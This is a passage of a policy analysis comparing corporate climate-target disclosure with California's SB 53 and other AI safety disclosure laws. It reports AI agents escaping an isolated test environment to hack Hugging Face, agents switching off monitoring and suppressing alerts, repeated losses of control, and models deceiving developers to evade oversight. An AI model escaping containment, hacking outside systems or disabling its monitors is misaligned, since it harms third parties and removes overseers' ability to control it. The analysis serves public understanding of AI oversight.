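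### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

Banks emit little themselves, so their climate targets mostly concern the companies they finance. The main group for such targets was the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which the UN Environment Programme's finance initiative launched in 2021. It had nearly 150 members at its peak, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). Members promised to bring their lending and investments to net zero by 2050 and align them with limiting warming to 1.5°C, according to the Washington Examiner's *International climate banking alliance calls it quits after defections*.

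American banks began to leave the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in December 2024, a month after Donald Trump won the presidential election, and the six largest had all left by early January. Large Canadian banks followed that month, and HSBC and Barclays left in the summer. Insurance Journal (2025) notes that some US lawmakers had accused members of breaking antitrust law, which bars competitors from making certain agreements that restrict trade. The lawmakers argued that banks could not legally make a joint decision to stop financing an industry.

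To keep its members, the Net-Zero Banking Alliance issued guidance in April 2025 that gave banks more flexibility over their climate targets, according to Argus Media's *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (2025). More banks left anyway. On 27 August, UNEP FI (2025) announced a vote on replacing the alliance with published guidance that any bank could use, and the alliance closed on 3 October. A similar group for asset managers had suspended its activities earlier that year, shortly after BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left (ESG Dive, 2025).

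The closure may have had little effect on lending, because membership had not clearly affected it. In *Business as Usual* (2024), Parinitha Sastry, Emil Verner and David Marques-Ibanez used records of bank loans in Europe to compare banks that had made net-zero commitments with banks that had not. Both groups treated high-emitting borrowers much the same, but the committed banks got better ESG ratings. Similarly, Jiang, Kim and Lu found that companies won praise for setting a target but got little attention for it afterwards.

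Banks can leave a voluntary group without breaking any law, and many of those that left said they would keep their own targets. A year later, some were changing those targets. Sustainability Online's *Banks scaling back net-zero and climate commitments* (2026) reports that leading banks have scaled back or withdrawn their commitments.

### The companies' defence

Companies reply that they set their targets on assumptions about technology and government policy that turned out to be wrong. Air New Zealand gave up its 2030 target in July 2024, saying that new fuel-efficient aircraft were arriving late and that cleaner jet fuel was scarce and expensive. Airlines have little control over either problem. Governments have also moved to weaken climate policy. The EU has proposed to relax its carbon market and let carmakers sell petrol cars for longer, and Canada has abolished its consumer carbon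 tax.

Aldy and colleagues show how closely targets follow public policy. Some companies copy a government's goals or base their internal carbon price on an existing tax. Constellation Energy, an American electricity producer, promises carbon-free generation by 2040 "subject to policy support and technology advancements". A company that states its assumptions can fairly point to them if it misses the target, but Constellation's wording is so broad that it could cover almost any failure. An airline could help readers more by writing that its 2030 target assumes cleaner fuel will meet 10% of its needs. Readers could then check whether the fuel was available and whether the airline had tried to buy it.

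The defence is weaker when the company has changed its mind. Shell chose to sell less electricity, and BP expected higher returns from oil and gas. Jones's survey suggests that money is often the reason. EIN Presswire's *Emission Impossible*, a longer extract from his report, says 55% of the executives polled named cost, returns or competing investments as a likely reason to adjust or delay a target. Companies also look at what their rivals have promised. Burberry moved its net-zero date from 2040 to 2050, citing a better understanding of its supply chain and the plans of its competitors, according to a Bloomberg report quoted by Robson in *Run away, run away*, a blog hostile to climate policy. American plants cut emissions after seeing their rivals' figures, but a company that finds itself ahead may slow down.

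Revising a target openly is still better than keeping one the company no longer intends to meet, which misleads investors, or dropping it quietly, which leaves them to guess. IFRS S2, the ISSB's climate standard, sensibly requires companies to report progress against each target and explain any changes to it. Where a government has adopted the standard in full, a company would have more trouble dropping a target without explanation.

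The Science Based Targets initiative, which checks companies' targets, has also accepted part of the defence. According to MGR Online (2026), a Thai news site, the initiative's June 2026 standard lets a company that misses a five-year target keep its recognition if it proves that it used every means under its control. Large companies must have an outside assurer check their results. The allowance for missed targets rewards honest reporting, but the initiative must now judge whether a company tried its best, which is much harder than comparing two emissions figures.

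Companies have not abandoned climate targets in general, either. EHS Today's *Net Zero Commitments Continue* (2026) reports that 64% of the listed companies in one international survey have a net-zero target, about the same as in 2025.

It is less clear whether the targets reduce emissions. Klement's *About those net zero targets* describes a 2026 study by Dietz and Hastreiter of about 2,000 large companies. Three years after adopting a net-zero target, companies emitted about 15% less on average, but the result was not statistically significant. Jones found that 58% of S&P 500 companies with a target for Scope 1 emissions had reported flat or rising emissions since 2021. Starting from 2021 makes these companies look worse, because many were still recovering from the pandemic then.

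Government policy also makes the effect of a target hard to isolate. Suppose two identical factories each cut emissions from 100 tonnes to 80, one because of a carbon tax and the other because of a voluntary target. A researcher who overlooks the tax would see no difference between them and might conclude that the target achieved nothing.

### When a climate claim breaks the law

A company does not usually break the law by missing a target. The law punishes false or misleading statements, and a promise to halve emissions by 2030 is not false merely because the company fails to keep it. An investor would normally have to show that, when the company made the promise, it did not intend to keep it or had no reasonable basis for it. In private lawsuits by shareholders of listed companies, American law has since 1995 also protected predictions that come with meaningful warnings about what could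 go wrong, as well as predictions that the company did not know to be false.

Statements about the present are easier to test. In 2024 an Australian court ordered the fund manager Vanguard to pay A$12.9 million over a bond fund it had marketed as ethical. Vanguard had said that it screened the companies and governments whose bonds it bought, to exclude those involved in fossil fuels and certain other industries, but many had not been screened. The regulator had to prove that the statements were misleading, but not that Vanguard had meant to deceive anyone. It could show that they were misleading by comparing the fund's holdings with the list of issuers that had been screened, and Vanguard admitted most of the allegations.

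The SEC brought a similar case against DWS, the asset manager that Deutsche Bank controls. DWS had told clients that its analysts followed specific procedures for considering ESG risks, but the SEC found that it had not properly implemented them. DWS paid $19 million in 2023 without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC needed to show only negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care.

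A claim can contain a precise number and still be hard to challenge in court. New York's attorney general accused ExxonMobil of telling investors that it assumed one future cost of carbon while using a lower one to plan some of its projects. Exxon answered that these were separate measures, one for forecasting global energy demand and one for estimating the costs of individual projects. The law the state used did not require it to prove intent, but in December 2019 the judge ruled for Exxon, finding that the state had not proved any misstatement that would have misled a reasonable investor. The state lost partly because Exxon's published description was consistent with both measures. A rule prescribing how companies report their carbon price assumptions would have prevented that ambiguity.

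Vague claims are even harder to challenge. American courts generally dismiss investors' lawsuits over what they call puffery, general praise that no reasonable investor would rely on. A regulator can check a brewery's invoices if it writes that its cans contain 70% recycled aluminium, but no document could disprove a statement that it is "passionate about the planet". The commitments that raise a company's score on the cheap-talk index are therefore also among the safest for it to make.

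A company can be fined even for vague claims in some countries. German prosecutors fined DWS €25 million in 2025 over some of the vaguest language in its marketing, including the claim that ESG was an "integral part of our DNA". But they could show this was untrue only after a whistleblower came forward, police searched the company's offices and investigators spent years on the case.

Under European consumer law, an environmental claim can be unlawful because it is vague. In March 2024 a court in Amsterdam found that 15 of 19 environmental claims by the airline KLM were misleading, several because they suggested a benefit in general terms without explaining it. The campaigners who sued had to show that the claims could mislead an average consumer, not that KLM had lied. The court imposed no fine, and KLM had already stopped using the advertisements.

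Few lawsuits have been about a climate target itself. New York's attorney general sued the American arm of the meat company JBS in 2024, arguing that it had promised net zero by 2040 without a workable plan. JBS settled in November 2025 for $1.1 million and agreed to call net zero a goal rather than a commitment, which describes its intentions more accurately but promises consumers less.

### Saying less

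Some companies respond to these risks by saying less about the climate, a practice known as greenhushing. A company that does this may be hiding good work or removing a claim it could never support, and outsiders find it hard to tell which because the information is missing from its website either way.

Most of the evidence comes from surveys. South Pole, a consultancy that sells climate services and carbon credits, asked more than 1,200 companies about their climate plans in 2022. Nearly a quarter did not plan to publicise their science-based targets. The answers were self-reported, and South Pole has a commercial interest in the problem because it helps companies communicate.

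Canada offers a clearer example of companies reacting to a change in the law. In June 2024 its parliament required companies to back environmental claims about their business with evidence gathered by an internationally recognised method. The maximum penalty for a company was 3% of its worldwide revenue. Before the law took effect, the Pathways Alliance, a group of six oil sands producers, removed almost everything from its website, including its plans for capturing carbon dioxide, blaming uncertainty about the new rules. In November 2025 the government proposed loosening the rules, saying they were discouraging some companies from investing in environmental protection.

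The Canadian case shows that liability can change what companies publish within days. The public may not have lost reliable information, since the group may have been unable to support what it removed. Something similar may be happening in Europe, where fewer large companies now have "carbon neutral" targets. Trellis' *4 surprising charts about climate targets from the worlds 500 largest companies* suggests that EU rules on such claims may be part of the reason. One of those rules bans companies from calling a product carbon neutral only because they have paid for emissions cuts elsewhere, so legislators wanted companies to stop making some of these claims.

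American companies have a second reason to keep quiet, because politicians there have attacked them for having climate targets at all. The banks that left the alliance were accused of doing too much about the climate, not of exaggerating what they did, so tougher action against greenwashing would not have kept them in.

Penalties for false claims have a different effect when publication is compulsory. A British listed company has to publish its emissions figure even if it worries about being sued over it, so its safest course is to measure carefully. It can respond to the same worry about a voluntary target by dropping the target.

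## What the AI laws require developers to publish, and the first results

California's main AI law, SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act), requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. This comes close to punishing a company for missing a target it has published, which none of the climate disclosure laws does. The law took effect in January 2026. By December, a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking it, and a serious incident had exposed a gap in its reporting rules.

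### Who and what SB 53 covers

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later rounds of training. A developer of such a model is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Only large frontier developers need a safety framework. A start-up with $40 million in revenue that trained a frontier model would have to publish a short report on the model and notify the state of serious incidents, but it would not have to publish its safety procedures.

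The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human supervision; or evade the control of its developer or user. The definition would cover a model that helped a terrorist release a pathogen that killed 200 people, but not a chatbot that encouraged 60 people to injure themselves over a year.

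California passed SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Newsom asked researchers for an alternative, and their report became the basis for SB 53, according to A&O Shearman's *California adopts landmark AI law*. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing models that failed certain safety tests and required them to be able to shut a model down completely. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of nine sets of rules and proposals, found that the strictest American bills failed while those that mirrored industry practice became law. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

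### Ten topics and no prescribed measurements

A framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics. They fit, somewhat loosely, under the TCFD's four headings:

| TCFD heading | What SB 53 requires the framework to describe | Where SB 53 asks for more than the TCFD | What it does not require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Internal governance; use of national and international standards; when the framework will be updated | The developer must do what it describes | A stated role for the board |
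| Strategy | How risk assessments affect decisions to release a model or use it extensively inside the company | Covers harm to the public, not only to the company's finances | Scenario analysis, or any estimate of how likely a catastrophe is |
| Risk management | Safeguards; outside assessors; security of unreleased models; response to incidents; risks from internal use | Names specific dangers, such as a model getting around human oversight | Failure rates for safeguards, or the number of security breaches |
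| Metrics and targets | The thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk | Safeguards must follow from the results of the assessments | A common test, unit or threshold |

The framework is therefore mainly a narrative disclosure. The closest thing to a metric is in the transparency report, which a developer must publish by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. In it, large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved, but they choose the tests. Suppose two developers check whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. One reports that its model correctly answered 34% of the questions on an in-house exam. The other reports that a panel of biologists found "no significant increase in risk". Both have summarised their results, but a reader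 cannot tell which model is safer.

Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* makes the broader criticism that SB 53 asks developers to explain what they are doing rather than prove that it works, and does not define an adequate assessment. The law also lets a developer release a model that has failed the developer's own evaluations, unless its framework rules that out. These criticisms are fair, but the paper underrates the developer's duty to comply with its framework, which gives the state some control over conduct as well as reporting.

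### A duty to follow rules the developer can rewrite

Suppose a developer states in its framework that outside experts will test every new model for two weeks before release. If the developer releases a model after three days of testing, it has broken California law, even though the law doesn't require two weeks. If it had written only that it "works with outside experts where appropriate", the same release would probably have been lawful. Developers therefore have a reason to write vaguely, much as companies do when they fear being sued over a climate claim.

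A developer can also delete its two-week rule. SB 53 requires it to publish any materially changed framework, with a justification, within 30 days of the change, but gives no official the power to reject the justification. On a plain reading, the developer could even cut the testing first and publish its explanation four weeks later. The record would still be clearer than it is for the many climate targets that companies let lapse without saying so, because the old version, the new version and the stated reason should all be public.

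SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. For a developer with the minimum $500 million in revenue, that is 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the leading developers it is a far smaller share. A court case might harm a developer's reputation more than its finances.

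### What the state sees and the public does not

Some of the most useful information goes only to California's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers must send it summaries of the risks from using their own models internally, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law. Developers may also redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as they explain the redactions where possible and keep the full version for five years.

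Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The statute lists four kinds of incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without permission, and this results in death or injury;
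- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the last category covers near misses. From January 2027, the office must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the developers.

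The law also protects whistleblowers. A developer may not punish employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents for telling the attorney general that it has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on any investigation. These protections matter because the law relies on developers' descriptions of their own procedures, and an insider may be the only person who knows that a described procedure doesn't exist. German prosecutors needed a whistleblower to prove that DWS had exaggerated its ESG work. The new protection doesn't cover every engineer, but California's general whistleblower law covers the rest.

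### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish their safety protocols, but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. According to CSIS, it has no whistleblower protections of its own. New York legislators dropped a requirement for outside evaluation after fierce opposition, and California legislators added one to SB 53 in July 2025 but later removed it.

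Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026, requires annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor could check a developer's promise to test every model for two weeks by asking for the dated test records, which readers of a published framework cannot do. SB 53 only requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors, so a developer that uses none can comply by saying so.

In the European Union, developers of the most capable models can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its safety chapter has them send their frameworks and detailed reports on their models to the EU's AI Office. They publish only summaries, and only where this helps reduce the risks. The EU covers more models than California because its threshold is lower, at 10^25 operations, and it can designate models below that. It also covers more kinds of harm, including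 large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

A regulator that receives the full documents can ask about details that a developer would redact for the public. But campaigners, investors and rivals see less, and disclosure is supposed to work through them. The European approach resembles ordinary supervision more than a disclosure mandate, so its success will depend heavily on how well the AI Office reviews the documents it receives.

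### No federal statute by December 2026

Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by early December 2026. Federal law could still preempt, or override, the state laws. SB 53 expressly does not apply wherever that happens.

The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws without an act of Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for certain broadband funds. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a draft policy statement in which it argued that federal rules override some conflicting state laws. Neither the order nor the draft statement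 repeals SB 53.

Political pressure has worked better against bills that had not yet passed. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The White House wrote in February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

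The main bill in the House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, uses the same 10^26 threshold as California. Its July version would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November one of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If Congress passed the bill in that form, Illinois could probably keep its audits. Democrats will control both houses from January, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says the shape of any AI legislation is still unclear.

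### An illustration: sorting five commitments

Bingler and colleagues sorted climate commitments by whether they contained something quantifiable. The table below applies a similar test to five paraphrased statements from safety frameworks that developers published between April 2025 and February 2026. The five statements were hand-picked as illustrations and cannot show how precise the frameworks are overall. Developers also revise these documents often.

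| Commitment | Developer and date | Could an outsider tell whether it was kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about weapons | xAI, August 2025 | Precise: it sets a number, although xAI chooses the questions |
| Publish a report on risks every three to six months | Anthropic, February 2026 | Precise: a reader can check the dates |
| Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release | OpenAI, April 2025 | Imprecise: it gives no level of risk |
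| Delay a dangerous model only while holding a "significant lead" over competitors | Anthropic, February 2026 | Imprecise: it does not say how large a lead is significant |
| Add safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself once its hacking ability is rated "High" | OpenAI, April 2025 | Seemingly precise, but OpenAI and its critics disagreed about when it applied |

As with climate targets, a precise commitment can still be weak. Anthropic could publish every report on time without reducing any of the risks they describe. Commitments are also imprecise partly because there is no agreed way to measure how much a safeguard lowers the chance of a catastrophe, whereas a factory can calculate its emissions from its fuel bills.

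### What developers changed in the first year

There is little evidence that SB 53 made the leading developers publish much new material, since most of them already had frameworks, but it did change the legal status of those documents. Anthropic responded in December 2025 by publishing a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the law, and described its older and better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and able to go further than the law.

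Two months later, Anthropic rewrote the voluntary policy and removed its best-known promise, made in 2023, to pause training of more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them. Under the version that took effect on 24 February 2026, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new policy relies instead on published safety goals and regular risk reports.

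Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It also said that governments had been slow to act and that one company could not implement some of the strongest safeguards alone. The argument has some force, because one developer's pledge does not stop its rivals. But each rival can make the same argument, and if all of them accept it, none will pause. Companies that weakened their climate targets also pointed to competitors and a lack of government policy.

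SB 53 may have made strict pledges less attractive, because a developer now risks a penalty for breaking one in its official framework. Anthropic's stated reasons don't suggest that this was its motive, and it had already moved its legal commitments into a separate document. Having two documents does make it easier to keep an ambitious promise from being legally enforceable, although the attorney general could argue that both fit the statute's definition of a framework.

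Anthropic dropped the pledge openly and gave reasons, so journalists and critics could compare the two versions. Publication let readers see that the commitment was weaker, but it gave them no power to restore it.

### The first alleged breach

OpenAI's rule on hacking ability led to the first public accusation under SB 53. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and rated it "High" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI's framework required models with this rating to have special safeguards against behaviour such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

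OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high hacking ability with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. OpenAI conceded its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model.

This defence has two weaknesses. First, OpenAI had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute measures and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led the public rankings for completing tasks independently. Second, OpenAI explained its reading only when it released the model. If a developer can decide what a rule means at the moment it applies, the duty to comply is much weaker. However, the ambiguity may have been an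 honest drafting mistake, and a court might accept OpenAI's interpretation as reasonable.

The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No penalty over the release appears to have followed by December. The Midas Project could make its accusation only because OpenAI had published a rule specific enough to compare the release against.

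### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a testing environment that OpenAI had believed was isolated, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

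SB 53 requires frameworks to cover the risks of internal use, including models that get around human oversight, so legislators had foreseen this danger. Yet The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, reports that the attack triggered none of the law's disclosure rules. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage apparently fell far short of $1 billion. That left only the category for deceptive models, which also requires a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law's incident reports can therefore leave out dangerous failures that happen to cause little harm.

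OpenAI itself disclosed the attack and in August asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could breach another company's security and expose its confidential information. With this request, the largest American developer was saying that the law's reporting rules had missed OpenAI's own worst incident. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until after Newsom had signed it.

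The attack also showed how little readers could learn from published safety documents. In a letter of 4 August, attorneys general from several states wrote that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its isolated environment was actually isolated (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). OpenAI later admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). This admission is better evidence of a gap between what OpenAI described and what it did than the states' allegations are, because OpenAI had no reason to exaggerate it. The SEC's case against DWS concerned a similar gap.

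California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments, but ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and failed to follow its own internal policies. The state also says OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed fewer cases. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI developer had identified. It added that it had published detailed technical and independent reports on the attack and strengthened its safeguards, as the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports. No court has ruled on the claims yet.

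The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The unfair competition law covers misleading statements and can also punish violations of other statutes, so SB 53 might still play a part. Its penalties are smaller, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be:

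80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

The total could be much larger if a court counted every customer who was misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and to change its practices under a court order. That order could affect the company's conduct more than a fine.

Four days earlier, several public-interest groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same unfair competition law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own warnings. It cites a November filing in which Anthropic told prospective investors that a catastrophic AI incident might cause more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover. Both lawsuits use developers' disclosures as evidence against them. Other developers may respond by admitting less,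 as some companies did with their climate claims. The duty to report incidents therefore needs to cover near misses that developers would rather not disclose.

Later, in early October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, a disclosure that may test the existing duty. This is closer to the fourth kind of critical safety incident, but it would count only if the agents had used deception and shown a materially higher catastrophic risk. Incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services are confidential, so the public cannot find out whether OpenAI filed one.

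### Changes in conduct so far

After the July attack, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It also said it would test agents in more isolated environments and spend more on catching misbehaviour early. The attack and the threat of public and legal action that followed explain these steps better than the duty to publish a framework does. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported that OpenAI and five other companies also signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls in September. Any later improvement will therefore have several possible causes.

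SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, which is too short to establish its effects. The developers already had frameworks before the law, nobody has a consistent count of their earlier incidents, and the number of known incidents rose in 2026 partly because companies started looking for them. OpenAI's figure of more than 80 losses of control might reflect more dangerous models, better detection or both. The state's first summary of critical safety incidents, due in 2027, will not settle this if it leaves out attacks like the one on Hugging Face.

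## Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

It will take years to find out whether SB 53 changes what AI developers do. Until then, the climate record is the closest thing we have to evidence, but it applies only where publication affects a developer the way it affects a bank or a cement maker. A duty to publish can change a company's conduct through its investors, its customers and critics, its managers' own measurements, comparison with rivals, and penalties for false statements. AI developers meet the conditions for some of these mechanisms much better than for others.

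### Investors

*From Carbon to Code*, a March 2026 white paper published by the advisory firm Great Circle with the Omidyar Network, draws on dozens of interviews with people who built the TCFD, Climate Action 100+ and similar initiatives. Great Circle's founder, Dan Firger, sets out its lessons in the ImpactAlpha article *Responsible AI should be a top priority for impact investors*. He credits the success of climate finance to sponsorship by financial regulators, a simple message that climate change was a business issue, and gradual introduction over a decade. He blames the backlash against ESG partly on frameworks that expanded beyond financially material issues and partly on too many overlapping schemes. He advises presenting AI as a financial risk and working through financial regulators rather than technology ministries.

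That is sensible politics, given what happened to the CSRD. But financial materiality leaves out most of the harm in a catastrophe. Suppose a developer is worth $500 billion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $5 trillion. The expected harm to everyone is $5 billion a year:

0.001 × $5 trillion = $5 billion.

Shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, so their own expected loss is at most a tenth of that:

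0.001 × $500 billion = $500 million.

A government can in principle make a cement maker's investors care about carbon dioxide by taxing emissions, but it cannot make an AI developer's investors care in the same way about a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth, because a bankrupt company cannot pay the rest. Index funds have a better reason to care, since a disaster of that size would also reduce the value of their other holdings.

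Many investors also could not use securities filings to judge the leading developers. OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies when the Social Science Research Council paper *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* was written (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025). Antifraud law applied to both, but the SEC's regular reporting duties did not. A company once had to start reporting publicly when it reached 500 shareholders. In 2012 Congress raised the threshold to 2,000 shareholders, or 500 who don't meet certain tests of wealth or income, and stopped counting employees paid in shares. A fund that pools money from hundreds of people counts as one shareholder. Anthropic's November filing for prospective investors suggests that this gap may be closing.

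Even listed companies say little about the dangers of AI. Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 AI-related filings on Form 8-K, which American companies use to announce significant events, usually within four business days. The filings came from 1,741 companies between November 2022 and September 2025. A language model classified those with enough text:

| Tone of the filing | Filings | Share |
|---|---|---|
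| Positive | 4,952 | 67% |
| Negative | 1,367 | 18% |
| Neutral | 1,121 | 15% |

Most announced commercial agreements or financial results, and safety rarely came up. In 2024, 56% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, named AI as a risk in their annual reports, but Strauss and colleagues cite research that found such passages superficial. The SEC's staff had a similar problem when they counted mentions of climate change.

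The Omidyar Network has invested in Anthropic and funds the project behind the Social Science Research Council paper. That doesn't make either paper wrong, but the confidence both express in investors and financial regulators should not count as two independent opinions.

### Customers, campaigners and experts

A company choosing an AI coding assistant wants to know whether it writes good code and what it costs. If the same model helps a stranger make a pathogen, that company is no more likely to suffer than anyone else. Companies might care more about agents that break out of their controls, because those agents could damage the companies' own systems. But few companies could tell from a safety framework how likely such a breakout is.

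Campaigners and researchers are in a better position. Bingler and colleagues needed a language model to read 14,584 annual reports, whereas one person could read every large developer's framework in a few days. The Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI came from that kind of reading. The EPA's little-visited database suggests that a small group of expert readers may be enough.

Bommasani and colleagues argue for publishing information rather than only sending it to officials, because journalists, academics and civil society groups can then help hold developers to account. They also acknowledge the danger of "transparency washing", in which a government pursues transparency but nothing more substantial follows. Campaigners have no vote at a shareholders' meeting and usually no right to enter a laboratory, so their influence depends on whether an official, an employer or a large customer acts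 on what they find.

### Why there is no tonne of catastrophic risk

Managers learn from a disclosure duty when it makes them measure something new. SB 53 mostly requires developers to describe tests and procedures they already use. The quarterly summaries of risks from internal use may be an exception if they make a developer check what its own agents are doing, but the public doesn't see these summaries.

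Firger identifies the larger problem, that AI has no accepted metric comparable to greenhouse gas emissions. A tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage wherever it is emitted, so a company can add up the emissions from its plants and a reader can compare two companies. A developer cannot add a model's skill at biology to its skill at hacking, and it is unclear how much either raises the chance of a disaster.

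The obvious unit would be expected harm, meaning the probability of a disaster multiplied by its size. But the probability is mostly a matter of judgment. Suppose two experts see the same test results and consider an epidemic that would kill a million people. One puts the chance that the model helps cause it this year at 1 in 1,000, and the other at 1 in 100,000. Their estimates of expected deaths differ a hundredfold:

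1,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = 1,000 deaths; 1,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 10 deaths.

Two engineers with the same fuel bills should calculate nearly the same emissions. Until AI researchers disagree less about catastrophic risk, a published estimate of that risk will depend as much on who made it as on the model.

Developers can still measure and report parts of the problem, such as how often a safeguard fails in testing, how many days outsiders had access to a model, and what share of agents' activity was monitored. These figures help show whether a company is preparing for a serious accident, but not how likely one is.

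### Comparing a handful of rivals

In its critique of SB 53, Stanford Law School expected the law to cover five companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Even with xAI added, the list is short enough for every developer to study all its rivals. The plant managers in Tomar's study apparently cut emissions after seeing that a similar plant emitted less. An AI developer's security team might likewise copy a better way to isolate agents if a rival described it in enough detail.

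AI safety frameworks have no common unit for ranking developers, so developers have less fear of coming last. Comparison with rivals can also lead companies to lower their standards. Anthropic's voluntary policy now makes a pause depend on its lead over competitors, much as Burberry looked at its rivals before delaying its net-zero date.

SB 53 covers so few developers that a difference-in-differences study of it may never be possible. A few large plants could move even Downar and colleagues' estimate, which rested on 24 British companies. With five or six developers, one company's change of chief executive could hide the law's effect. There are also hardly any other developers to compare them with, since the leading American ones all do business in California, and a developer that avoids the state probably differs from them in many other ways.

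### Disasters that may never happen

Factories emit carbon dioxide every day, so a researcher can see within a year or two whether they emit less. Catastrophes are too rare for that. Suppose five developers each have an independent 1% chance a year of causing one, and a disclosure law cuts that to 0.5%. Ten years amount to 50 developer-years, so the chance of a decade without any catastrophe is:

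- without the law, 0.99^50 ≈ 61%;
- with the law, 0.995^50 ≈ 78%.

Even if a law halved the risk of a rare disaster, a decade without one would be the most likely result with or without the law. Politicians could therefore credit a useless law with preventing disasters, or repeal a good one because none had happened.

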